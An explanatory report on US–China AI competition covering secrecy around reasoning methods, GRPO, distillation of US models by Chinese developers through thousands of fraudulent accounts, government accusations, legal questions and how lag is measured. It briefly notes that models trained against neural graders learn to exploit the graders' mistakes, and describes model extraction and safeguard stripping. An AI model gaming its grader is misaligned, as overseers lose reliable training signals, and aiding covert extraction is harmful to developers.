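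The real lag was probably longer than 130 days, because OpenAI must have finished much of the work on o1 before announcing it. DeepSeek also had a head start because it had published its reinforcement learning algorithm in February 2024, seven months before o1 appeared. Several other developers followed within months. Epoch AI's analyst has heard, only by word of mouth, that Anthropic took about two weeks to reproduce the method.

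Some researchers at OpenAI suspected that DeepSeek had copied o1's answers instead of working out the method. DeepSeek told the referees of its *Nature* paper that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples written by OpenAI's models. One referee, Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, is quoted in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. He could not be completely sure, but he thought replications by other laboratories showed that the recipe was good enough without such copying.

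So OpenAI's secrecy seems to have delayed its strongest competitors by months, not years. DeepSeek already had a good base model and a suitable algorithm, and it learned from the announcement that training a model to reason in this way would work. But o1's method may have been unusually easy to guess, because the central idea is simple and a program can check whether it works on maths problems. A method that depends on hundreds of small adjustments, or on data that no one else has, could stay secret for much longer. Outsiders also never hear of the methods that competitors failed to work out, so the known cases make secrecy look less effective than it is.

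### What a full recipe looks like

DeepSeek disclosed far more about R1 than OpenAI had about o1. Its algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), makes reinforcement learning cheaper. PPO normally trains a second model to estimate how well the first is likely to do. GRPO instead has the model answer each question several times and compares the answers with one another. If G answers earn the rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of answer i is

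Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation. Suppose the model answers a question 16 times and four of the answers are correct. Each correct answer earns a reward of 1 and each wrong one earns 0, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. A correct answer then has an advantage of 1.73 and a wrong one −0.58. Training makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely, with a limit on how far the model may change in one step. If all 16 answers are right, or all are wrong, there is no difference to learn from. A developer therefore needs problems that its model solves only some of the time.

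*DeepSeek-R1* also gives the training settings. Each training step of R1-Zero used 32 questions with 16 answers each, and an answer could be up to 32,768 tokens long, a limit later raised to 65,536. The paper can also help readers avoid some failed experiments, because it warns that when another neural network grades the answers in a long training run, the model learns to exploit the grader's mistakes. DeepSeek therefore used fixed rules to grade maths and code, and used graders trained on preferences for only the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage.

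The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), since updated to cover R1, explains that the order of the stages matters because the model's reasoning is fragile early on, and rewards from a neural network become usable only after the earlier stages have made that reasoning more stable.

Readers still had to do the training themselves. R1-Zero generated 512 answers per step over 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million answers in total. Scientific American reports that R1 cost $294,000 to train, on top of about $6 million for the base model. DeepSeek did not publish its training data. But anyone who didn't want to repeat the work could download the weights.

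### How American companies stopped publishing

The companies that published the Transformer and the scaling laws no longer explain how they train their best models. OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's design when it launched the model in March 2023. According to the blog post *late o1 thoughts* (2024), leaks and other clues gradually led to a consensus that GPT-4 was a mixture-of-experts model made of eight parts with 220 billion parameters each. The mixture-of-experts method had already been published, so the leaks revealed which known method OpenAI had chosen and at what size.

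Meta kept its models open for longer. In July 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote an essay in favour of open models, but by April 2026 the company was reportedly preparing to keep the weights of its next generation private. Epoch AI notes that Meta then said it would "eventually" offer open versions.

Today even safety reviews leave out much of the technical evidence. In autumn 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) contains the main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it was removing information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

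American companies still publish benchmark scores, safety tests and some open-weight models. In late 2026 they also began to release figures they had long kept secret, because they want a common measure for pacing AI development. On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a curve showing the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) responded on 4 December with the same curve for Anthropic's models. The same day, Kaplan's colleague Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. He acknowledged that Anthropic would lose some of its competitive advantage by disclosing this, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

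A competitor can learn from these figures where to look for improvements, even though they don't explain the methods. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. The gains must therefore have come mainly from later stages of training. By 6.35 the next morning in Beijing, the AI news outlet 机器之心 had published a detailed article in Chinese on the loss curves, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

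### How much Chinese research builds on American work

Almost every Chinese language model depends on the Transformer, but it is much harder to tell how much recent Chinese research draws on recent American research. The best available counts concern models. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, searched research papers by company scientists for references to language models. Companies in both countries referred to models from both, with a modest preference for models from their own country. Chinese programmers also used American open models extensively.

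A reference of this kind may mean that a team built on Llama, or only that it compared its own model with Llama. Citations of American papers would also be hard to interpret, because a team may cite a paper out of politeness, and teams often don't cite methods that everyone uses. So the counts show that Chinese researchers follow American work closely, but not how much slower they would be without it.

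China is now also a major source of research. Jin and colleagues rank it first in the world by number of AI publications. After the export controls of October 2022, Chinese researchers focused more on methods that save compute, such as compressing models, running them more efficiently and fine-tuning only a few of their parameters. The chip shortage may have caused this shift, but the timing alone doesn't prove it. American developers can use these methods too.

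### What comes back from China

DeepSeek's best-known contribution to model design is multi-head latent attention (MLA). While generating text, a Transformer normally stores a record of every earlier token, which takes up a lot of chip memory when the text is long. MLA compresses these records into a much smaller form and reconstructs what it needs from them, so the same chips can serve more users or handle longer documents.

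GRPO has had more visible influence. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, told Scientific American in September 2025 that almost all of that year's work on reinforcement learning for language models might owe something to R1. Slides from Stanford's 2026 reinforcement learning course, CS224R, cover GRPO and R1-Zero directly after OpenAI's o1 and o3.

Research on optimisers, the rules that turn a model's errors into changes to its weights, has gone back and forth between the United States and China. Keller Jordan, a researcher in the United States, and several collaborators published an optimiser called Muon in late 2024. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, adapted it for very large models, added a limit that keeps training stable, and published the result as MuonClip, which American companies can now use.

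American developers also use Chinese models directly. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, describes prominent ones that build products on Chinese open models. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* cites a count in which the share of new adaptations of open models based on Alibaba's Qwen rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. Sequoia invests in AI start-ups and wants American companies to sell those start-ups the right to train on frontier models, so it has an interest in making dependence on Chinese models look serious.

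Its most specific example is Thinking Machines, an American developer that pretrained its Inkling model independently but began fine-tuning with data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Thinking Machines could legally use Kimi this way, but not GPT or Claude. If Moonshot trained Kimi on Claude's answers, as Anthropic alleges, some of Claude's abilities may have returned to the United States through Kimi.

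It is hard to tell how much American companies rely on Chinese work, partly because they may prefer not to mention it. Jin and colleagues found that US patents often name Llama, ChatGPT and Claude but almost never Qwen or DeepSeek, even though company researchers use the Chinese models in their papers. They suspect that lawyers and concerns about political scrutiny keep the Chinese names out of patents.

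This exchange limits how much published methods can improve China's relative position. A DeepSeek paper also helps OpenAI, which has more compute to apply it. Epoch AI therefore doubts that shared methods can make up for a tenfold gap in compute.

### How much better methods are worth

Researchers usually measure progress in methods by how much less compute a developer needs to reach the same result. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that the compute needed to match a well-known image classifier from 2012 had fallen 44-fold by 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year. Chips improving at their historical rate would have given an 11-fold gain over the same period. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put the gain in training efficiency at about threefold a year.

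A newer estimate is higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale of capability. They then assumed that a model's capability C depends on its training compute F and the quality of its methods b:

C = k ln F + b

The factor k is the gain from extra compute. To estimate it, they compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama, because the models in each generation shared the same methods and data. The average was 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of

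exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

At this rate, a developer whose methods are a year out of date needs six times as much compute to match a competitor, and one whose methods are four months out of date needs about 1.8 times as much. A company can therefore gain a lot by learning a method early, even if it would have discovered it independently a year later.

The figure of six is very uncertain. It depends heavily on k, and the three Llama generations give central estimates of 4, 5 and 20. With statistical uncertainty included, the range is from no gain to a 50-fold gain. The calculation also assumes that methods help small and large training runs equally, which Davidson and others doubt. Ho and colleagues left out distilled models, so copying from a teacher model should not inflate the result much. But b includes better training data as well as better algorithms, and a dataset described in a paper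 is not always released with it.

By the same estimate, frontier models improved by 0.55 points a year on the combined scale, and would still have improved by about 0.3 points a year with no increase in training compute. Better methods and data would account for slightly more than half of the progress. Kaplan goes further and writes that algorithmic progress has dominated capability growth in recent years. He has access to Anthropic's internal data, and the low training compute of most recent Claude models supports his claim.

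Finding methods still takes a lot of compute. Kaplan himself calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Much of this pays for serving customers, but some pays for the experiments behind those efficient training runs. A competitor who learns the results can avoid part of that expense.

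Efficient methods also make it harder to decide what is safe to publish. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses a plan for international control of AI that would let developers publish their algorithms, because inspectors would monitor every computing cluster large enough to use them. If a frontier model takes fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, smaller, unmonitored clusters may soon be enough. Another user replied that McCandlish had said this only of "most" Claude models, and that the strongest ones probably took more. The concern remains for the next generation of methods, and it is one reason some people want developers to publish less.

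## What is known about distillation of US models in China

Chinese scientists have published many accounts of training models on answers from GPT and Claude, and anyone can check these accounts. The evidence is weaker for the largest alleged campaigns, because it comes only from the American companies that say they detected them. The US government has made further accusations, with less detail.

### What Chinese researchers have published

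The Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, published on 17 November 2026, traces how distillation spread from academic experiments into industry. Researchers had US models answer questions, write code and solve difficult problems. Companies then developed software to automate the process, and specialist workers prepared the material for training smaller Chinese models. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction was reuse, because a team can keep a good answer from one expensive query and train on it as often as it likes.

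An early example is *O1 Replication Journey* (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2024), which came from Shanghai Jiao Tong University ten weeks after OpenAI announced o1. The researchers selected about 5,000 of o1's answers to maths problems, choosing answers that included reflection on their own steps. They used GPT-4o mini to translate these into Chinese, which produced 10,750 training examples in the two languages. After fine-tuning on the examples, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B scored 87.2 on a test of open-ended questions, up from 77.2, although the examples covered only maths. But its score on a test of general facts in Chinese fell from 69.1 to 62.7, and its score on one of three safety tests fell from 92 to 86.5.

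In a separate experiment, the team trained a Qwen maths model on tens of thousands of examples from o1. The paper's title says this model surpassed o1-preview, the larger of the two versions OpenAI had released. On AIME, it solved 13 of 30 problems, compared with 12 for o1-preview and 21 for the smaller o1-mini.

Huang and colleagues are unusually frank about having distilled OpenAI's o1. They describe this kind of distillation as widespread but often undisclosed, and warn that researchers who depend on it may stop developing their own methods. In a footnote, they refer to OpenAI's terms of use and say that they distilled o1 strictly for research and will not disclose everything publicly.

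In April 2025, researchers at Alibaba's cloud computing division described a more systematic process in *DistilQwen2.5* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2025). They used Alibaba's own Qwen-max as the teacher model for Chinese text, and OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o for other languages. The teachers wrote variations on existing instructions, answered them, checked the answers for factual errors and picked the most useful examples. The researchers used these examples to train small Qwen models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters.

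The largest student improved modestly, from 31.4 to 34.9 on AlpacaEval, a test in which another language model judges the answers. The smallest student's score almost doubled, from 2.5 to 4.9. Nearly all of these gains came from training on the teachers' text. A second stage, in which the students learned to match the output probabilities of larger Qwen models, added less than 0.2 points to either score. Alibaba then released the students for anyone to download.

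In a third example from the Reuters review, dated February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan had GPT-4o write plans for AI agents working together on programming problems. They then used the plans to train a smaller model to organise such work.

AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) reports a Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents with military links, most of them collected by the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group. In one paper, an intelligence and cyber-warfare unit of the People's Liberation Army wanted a model that could work with sensitive source code. The unit considered outside models unsuitable for classified material, so it used GPT-3.5 to summarise code and trained a Chinese model on the summaries. The Chinese model was meant to run entirely inside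 military networks. Researchers at the North University of China, which has close links to the weapons industry, used Claude 3 Haiku to generate data for a model that monitors social media.

Some of the other military papers concern distillation in its original sense. Scientists at the National University of Defence Technology shrank an image-processing model so that it could run on a drone, which doesn't require an American language model. A count of Chinese papers on distillation would therefore include some that aren't about copying US models.

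The published papers are the most reliable evidence because researchers had little reason to claim falsely that they had used an American model as a teacher. The papers show that universities, military institutes and one of China's largest technology companies have distilled US models. But most of them describe small student models or a few thousand training examples, and the teachers were often cheap or older models. They provide little information about how DeepSeek, Moonshot or Alibaba trained their strongest models, and a company that had broken a supplier's terms to train such a model would be unlikely to publish a paper about it.

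### What the American companies have reported

The largest published counts come from Anthropic. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), the company accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed almost four fifths of the exchanges to MiniMax and about 1% to DeepSeek.

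Anthropic made a larger accusation, against Alibaba, in a letter dated 10 June to the two leading members of the Senate Banking Committee. *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026) reports that Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen laboratory of conducting more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June, or about 640,000 exchanges a day. Anthropic told the senators that distillation could help China sooner match Mythos Preview, Anthropic's most advanced model at the time. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters.

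| Company | Exchanges | What Anthropic says the company wanted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers for reinforcement learning, politically acceptable answers to sensitive questions |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | Agents, tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Agents for coding, tool use |
| Alibaba | over 28.8 million | Software engineering, agents |

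The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude* is the source for what Alibaba allegedly targeted. The targets resemble those of the earlier campaigns and match what Claude was best at.

SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October 2026 report by an American policy group, gives a total of at least 44.8 million exchanges, but the figures for the four companies add up to 45.35 million. The difference seems to come from rounding. Anthropic's three figures from February add up to 16.55 million, but its announcement said "over 16 million", and adding the remaining 28.8 million to 16 million gives 44.8 million. All of these numbers are minimums, and they cover different periods.

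OpenAI made similar accusations in a memo to Congress in February. Axios reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic blamed Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, for wide-scale distillation. Earlier, when DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI accused it of extracting the reasoning traces that OpenAI's API hides. Google's Gemini models used to show their reasoning traces, and Lambert, writing in Interconnects, suspects that Google began hiding them because it feared distillation.

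### How Anthropic identified the companies

The people using the accounts hid their identities, so Anthropic had to infer who they were from internet addresses, technical data attached to the requests and the infrastructure behind them. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. Anthropic says it has high confidence in all three of its February attributions.

Anthropic traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers. For Moonshot, data in the requests matched the public profiles of senior staff. Anthropic caught the MiniMax campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. The campaign's timing also fitted MiniMax's published product plans. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

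Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic's post contains counts, descriptions and one approximate example of a prompt, but not the underlying records, although Anthropic wrote that it was making the evidence available to everyone with a stake in the outcome. Some of the disguised accounts also carried requests from unrelated customers, so Anthropic had to decide which exchanges to count. SCSP calls the figures the provider's allegations and cautions that an intermediary's presence doesn't prove that all its customers are distilling.

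Even the complete records would show only what went out of Anthropic's systems. Only the developer knows whether it trained on the answers, for which model, and how many it threw away. Lambert thinks the DeepSeek accounts probably belonged to a small team that much of the company didn't know about. Engineers also use Claude for ordinary programming, but that would not explain the tens of thousands of variations on the same prompt that Anthropic describes.

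Anthropic's post also uses the numbers to argue for chip export controls, so the company has an interest in how people read them. But OpenAI has accused some of the same companies, and the Chinese papers show that the practice is real. It is reasonable to believe that large-scale collection took place, but the exact counts and the attribution of every exchange call for more caution.

Outsiders can find some evidence of distillation in the finished models. Chinese models sometimes identify themselves as Claude, which Lambert attributes to fine-tuning on Claude's text, where such phrases regularly appear. Other analysts compare the words that different models use unusually often. Epoch AI notes that the results could mean DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to Gemini's.

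Epoch AI's analyst isn't sure how much weight to give this method, partly because he has also heard suggestions that Anthropic may have trained on text from DeepSeek. AI-written text is common on the web, which is how OpenAI's answers reached DeepSeek's base model. A shared phrase doesn't show whether a developer bought the text through disguised accounts or picked it up from public pages.

### How much text this could be

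The amount of data obtained depends on the length of the exchanges as well as their number, and Anthropic hasn't published the length. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens. Its analyst rounded MiniMax's 13 million exchanges down to 10 million and multiplied by 10,000 tokens per exchange, a length he got from Lambert. Lambert uses a range of 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, which gives the following amounts.

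| Company | Tokens, at 10,000 to 25,000 per exchange | Compared with DeepSeek's R1 distillation set (4.3 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 1.5 to 3.8 billion | 0.3 to 0.9 times |
| Moonshot | 34 to 85 billion | 8 to 20 times |
| MiniMax | 130 to 325 billion | 30 to 76 times |
| Alibaba | 288 to 720 billion | 67 to 167 times |

Even Epoch AI's lower estimate for MiniMax is some 25 times the roughly 4 billion tokens of the R1 experiment. Lambert notes that the fine-tuning data for Olmo 3, an open American model he worked on, came to 20 billion tokens, and he thinks ten times as much would be very reasonable. The volume attributed to MiniMax or Alibaba would therefore be enough for a large part of a model's post-training. It would not replace pretraining, since 130 billion tokens is less than 1% of the text that DeepSeek used to pretrain V3.

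However, the comparison with R1 probably overstates how much useful text the campaigns collected. DeepSeek's 4.3 billion tokens exclude the wrong solutions it discarded, while the exchanges with Claude are a raw total. Agents, which are programs that work through long tasks, also usually send the whole history back to the model at every step. If Lambert's token range includes those repeats, the amount of new text is much smaller. Anthropic's post doesn't define an exchange, so there is no way to correct for this.

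Lambert points out that volume is also a crude guide to effect, because more answers from a teacher model don't always make a better student model. He expects DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges to have had a negligible influence on its next large model. That is plausible, although DeepSeek's own experiment with a few thousand traces showed that a small, well-chosen set can change a model considerably. Lambert thinks the data could have meaningfully improved post-training at MiniMax and Moonshot, without being crucial to how good their models are.

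### What Washington has alleged

The White House made its first broad accusation in the Kratsios memo of 23 April 2026. According to ASIS's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in 'Industrial-Scale Campaign'*, the memo describes coordinated campaigns that used tens of thousands of disguised accounts and tricked models into exposing proprietary information. Kratsios also said that copying models this way can strip out their safeguards. The number of accounts is close to the figure Anthropic published two months earlier, so it is unclear how much of the government's evidence is independent of the companies.

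The Chinese embassy called the claims "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. The State Department then took the US case to other governments, cabling American diplomats around the world to draw attention to Chinese companies' efforts to take intellectual property from US AI laboratories, according to a commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai. Science and Technology Daily's *U.S. 'Distillation' Hype on China's AI Is Absurd* (2026) presents the cable as groundwork for further measures against China.

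The accusations became more specific after Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July. According to *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions on 21 July against laboratories that had built their models on "theft", and said the government was finding "watermarks" of US models in many Chinese ones. The next day, according to the same paper, Kratsios said that Moonshot had built a sophisticated platform to copy Anthropic's Fable model while evading detection.

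A watermark is normally a statistical pattern that a developer puts into a model's text so that it can recognise the text later. If American companies had done this and the pattern turned up in a Chinese model's text, it would be much better evidence of distillation than a model calling itself Claude. But Bessent may have used the word loosely for any trace of an American model, and a trace would not show how the American model's text got into the Chinese model.

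Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably came out too late to have influenced K3 as a teacher, although it could help future models. Anthropic had also temporarily disabled Fable worldwide on 12 June, less than five weeks before K3's release, after the Commerce Department restricted it. Moonshot may well have collected answers from Fable, as Kratsios said, without using them to train K3. It may also have trained K3 on answers from earlier versions of Claude, which would fit Anthropic's account from February. Moonshot denied building K3 by distillation and credited its own innovations.

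Also in July, US Commerce Department officials raised the matter privately with Chinese regulators in Chengdu, three people familiar with the meetings told Reuters. The US officials warned that some of the collection could amount to theft of intellectual property. According to a US official, the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting where the conduct did constitute theft, but made no concrete commitments. Reuters asked the Commerce Department and China's Cyberspace Administration for comment, but its article quotes no response from either.

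On 8 September, three US security agencies published an advisory accusing six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Beijing dismissed this accusation too, The Next Web reported in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*. That article also points to a commercial motive that neither government mentions. Chinese open-weight models have undercut American ones on price for two years, and buyers may see the low price differently if Washington persuades them that it results from theft.

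### How convincing the Chinese replies are

China's fullest official answer to the Kimi K3 accusations is the Ministry of Commerce statement *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. CSET, which translated it, calls it the Chinese government's first direct response on K3. The ministry flatly denies that Chinese companies have distilled US models and argues that distillation is widespread in both countries.

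The two points could both be true if Chinese companies distilled only their own models and each other's. But the flat denial is hard to reconcile with the *DistilQwen2.5* paper, in which Alibaba employees name GPT-4 and GPT-4o as their teacher models. A denial that a particular flagship model was distilled from a particular American one would be easier to defend. Moonshot's statement on K3 is closer to that narrower denial, as was DeepSeek's earlier denial that R1 had learned from OpenAI's reasoning examples. But neither company has published the data that would prove its claim.

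The second point is stronger. American developers routinely use distillation, mostly from their own models, and the documents that Reuters reviewed suggest Beijing regards the technique as ordinary industrial policy. Government papers encourage distillation as a way to make AI cheaper and easier to use in factories, but they don't instruct companies to distil American models.

Chinese officials also accuse the United States of "hegemonism" and say its companies have done similar things. Some Americans partly agree. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella has pointed out that the complaints are ironic, because Anthropic trained its own models on huge amounts of internet data without permission. The September advisory's answer is that getting round access controls is different from collecting text on the open web. The Next Web accepts that the distinction is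 real but considers it narrower than the advisory's language suggests.

### What is lawful and what is not

Distillation is not illegal in itself, and the US government doesn't claim that it is. Kratsios wrote in July that legitimate distillation plays a vital role in open innovation, and objected only to large-scale, covert distillation aimed at stealing proprietary technology (Axios, *White House draws new AI line on China*, 2026). Developers may distil their own models, and other developers' open-weight models if the licence allows it.

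Using answers from GPT or Claude to train a competitor is mainly a contract issue. OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's forbid it without permission. Fortune (2026) wrote that Anthropic had accused the three companies of violating "corporate law", but Anthropic's post refers to its terms of service and its ban on access from China. A customer that breaks those rules can lose its account or be sued, but breaking them is not in itself a crime.

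Until now companies have rarely enforced these clauses. Lambert recalls that US academics and open-model developers worried about them in 2022 and 2023, but that the worry faded in 2024 because no one had taken action against the smaller developers. This history makes it harder to distinguish violations from normal practice. A university group that fine-tunes a model on 5,000 answers may be breaking the same clause as a company that collects 28.8 million.

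A company that gets access to a US model under a false identity may be liable for the deception, whatever it does with the model's answers. Fedasiuk argues that the Chinese companies' systematic fraud is the objectionable part of their conduct, and that the United States should punish the fraud, not distillation itself.

Trade-secret law might also apply, but probably not to everything a model writes. In the United States, a trade secret must have value because it is secret, and its owner must have taken reasonable steps to protect it. An answer that a company sells to any paying customer hardly qualifies. The company would have a stronger case over a reasoning trace that it hides, particularly if someone obtained the trace by misrepresentation. The accused could reply that they reverse engineered the model's reasoning by studying a product, which is generally lawful.

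US copyright law does little to prevent distillation, because it generally doesn't protect text that has no human author. Osmonbekov (2026) reports that current export controls don't cover unauthorised distillation at scale, so a Chinese developer that can't legally import a restricted chip may still be able to collect answers from a model running on such chips without breaking export rules.

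## How far behind Chinese models are

On broad tests of ability, the best Chinese models usually reach a given level about four to eight months after the first American model does. On other tests, the lag is as short as five or six weeks. Estimates differ partly because the lag varies by skill, and a Chinese model can lead in web design and be far behind in mathematics. Estimates also differ because analysts choose different tests, models and dates.

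### How analysts measure a lag

Analysts measure the lag by comparing the dates on which American and Chinese models first reached the same level on some scale of capability. This gives a backward-looking lag, which is how long ago American models were where Chinese models are now. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, a newsletter essay by scaling01 (2026), distinguishes this from a forward-looking lag, which is how long Chinese developers will take to reach today's American level. People often want to know the forward-looking lag, but it has to be forecast.

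A single benchmark doesn't work as a scale for long, because good models soon answer nearly all its questions. The Epoch Capabilities Index therefore combines many benchmarks, using the approach of Ho and colleagues with regularly updated data. The statistics come from educational testing, where examiners have to compare students who sat different exams. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the score a model should get on a benchmark depends on the model's capability C and on the benchmark's difficulty D and slope α:

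expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The benchmark's slope determines how quickly expected scores rise with capability near that point. ARC-AGI and WeirdML both have a difficulty of 145.4, but ARC-AGI has a steeper slope. If a model's capability rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, but only from 39% to 59% on WeirdML.

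Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, so it can compare models that were not run on the same tests. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch AI sets the scale by putting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It gives every other model a 90% interval for its position relative to those two.

Epoch AI measures the lag by taking the best Chinese model available on each day and counting how long ago the leading American model last scored the same or worse, treating scores within one point as equal. It found that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a minimum of four months and a maximum of 14. The maximum dates from May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed the original GPT-4. The calculation covers models released up to December 2025, but Epoch AI has since published scores for newer ones.

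### Kimi K3 as a worked example

When Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, it claimed the model performed "competitively" with Claude Fable 5, which Gordon (2026) called the most advanced widely available model at the time. Epoch AI's newer index scores put K3 well below Fable 5, between two OpenAI models from earlier in the year.

| Model | Released | Score | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
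| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | 156.2 | 153.7 to 159.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 157.3 | 154.7 to 159.7 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | 158.6 | 156.1 to 161.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |

GPT-5.4 Pro was the first American model to score at least as high as K3. It came out 133 days before K3, so the lag is 4.4 months. GPT-5.3 Codex, which scored about a point less than K3, came out 161 days earlier, or 5.3 months. American developers probably reached K3's level between those two releases.

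The intervals make the 4.4-month estimate much less exact. If K3's true score is at the bottom of its interval, GPT-5.2 Pro had matched it by 11 December 2025, and the lag is 7.1 months. If it is at the top, no American model matched it until GPT-5.5 Pro on 23 April, and the lag is 2.8 months. The American scores are uncertain too, so it is more accurate to give the lag as three to seven months.

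The lag also depends on the date of measurement. On 15 July, the day before K3's release, the best Chinese model was Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, and American models had reached its level 7.1 months earlier. K3's release cut the lag by almost three months, to about four. The lag then grows by a day each day until a better Chinese model appears.

### Why other measures disagree

The US government's figure for spring 2026 is higher. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the Commerce Department, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI (2026) put the model about eight months behind the frontier, roughly level with GPT-5. The model was about two months behind according to DeepSeek's own test results.

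The choice of benchmarks explains the difference. On three sets of competition maths problems, V4 scored 96% or 97% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96% to 100%. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which models rewrite programs in another language, V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On a mostly secret set of abstract puzzles, V4 scored 46% and GPT-5.5 scored 79%. CAISI had committed to its list of benchmarks in advance, so it did not pick them because V4 did badly on them.

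CAISI's department also runs the chip controls and is hardly neutral about Chinese AI, but the Epoch index gives almost the same estimate for V4. It scored 149.2, just under GPT-5, which came out eight and a half months earlier. Z.ai's GLM-5.1 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, both released earlier that April than V4, scored about 151, which puts the Chinese frontier only five months behind. The intervals for the three Chinese models overlap, so their order is uncertain.

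The official assessment of Kimi K3 covered only cyberattacks. CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked K3 to build working attacks from 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model at such work (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). K3 never achieved the most serious result, running code of its choice on the target. The best American models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

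The two institutes also had K3 attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models, though it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The assessment doesn't give a lag in months, but Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, took it to show a lag of about six months in cyber capabilities. In the Council's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), he put China's overall lag at six to eight months.

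AISI's earlier *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated GLM-5.2's lag on two kinds of test. On short, separate tasks, GLM-5.2 matched a Claude model released four months before it. On long attacks against simulated networks, it only got as far as a Claude model released almost seven months before GLM-5.2. AISI treats the second comparison as weaker evidence because AISI has fewer simulated networks than short tasks.

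The estimate at the low end comes from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely used ranking on which scaling01 found K3 only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind. Tests of agents and short programming jobs make up 58% of the index's weight, and K3 is good at both. If scaling01's trend lines continued, Chinese models would overtake American ones on this index in late 2027, but never on Epoch AI's.

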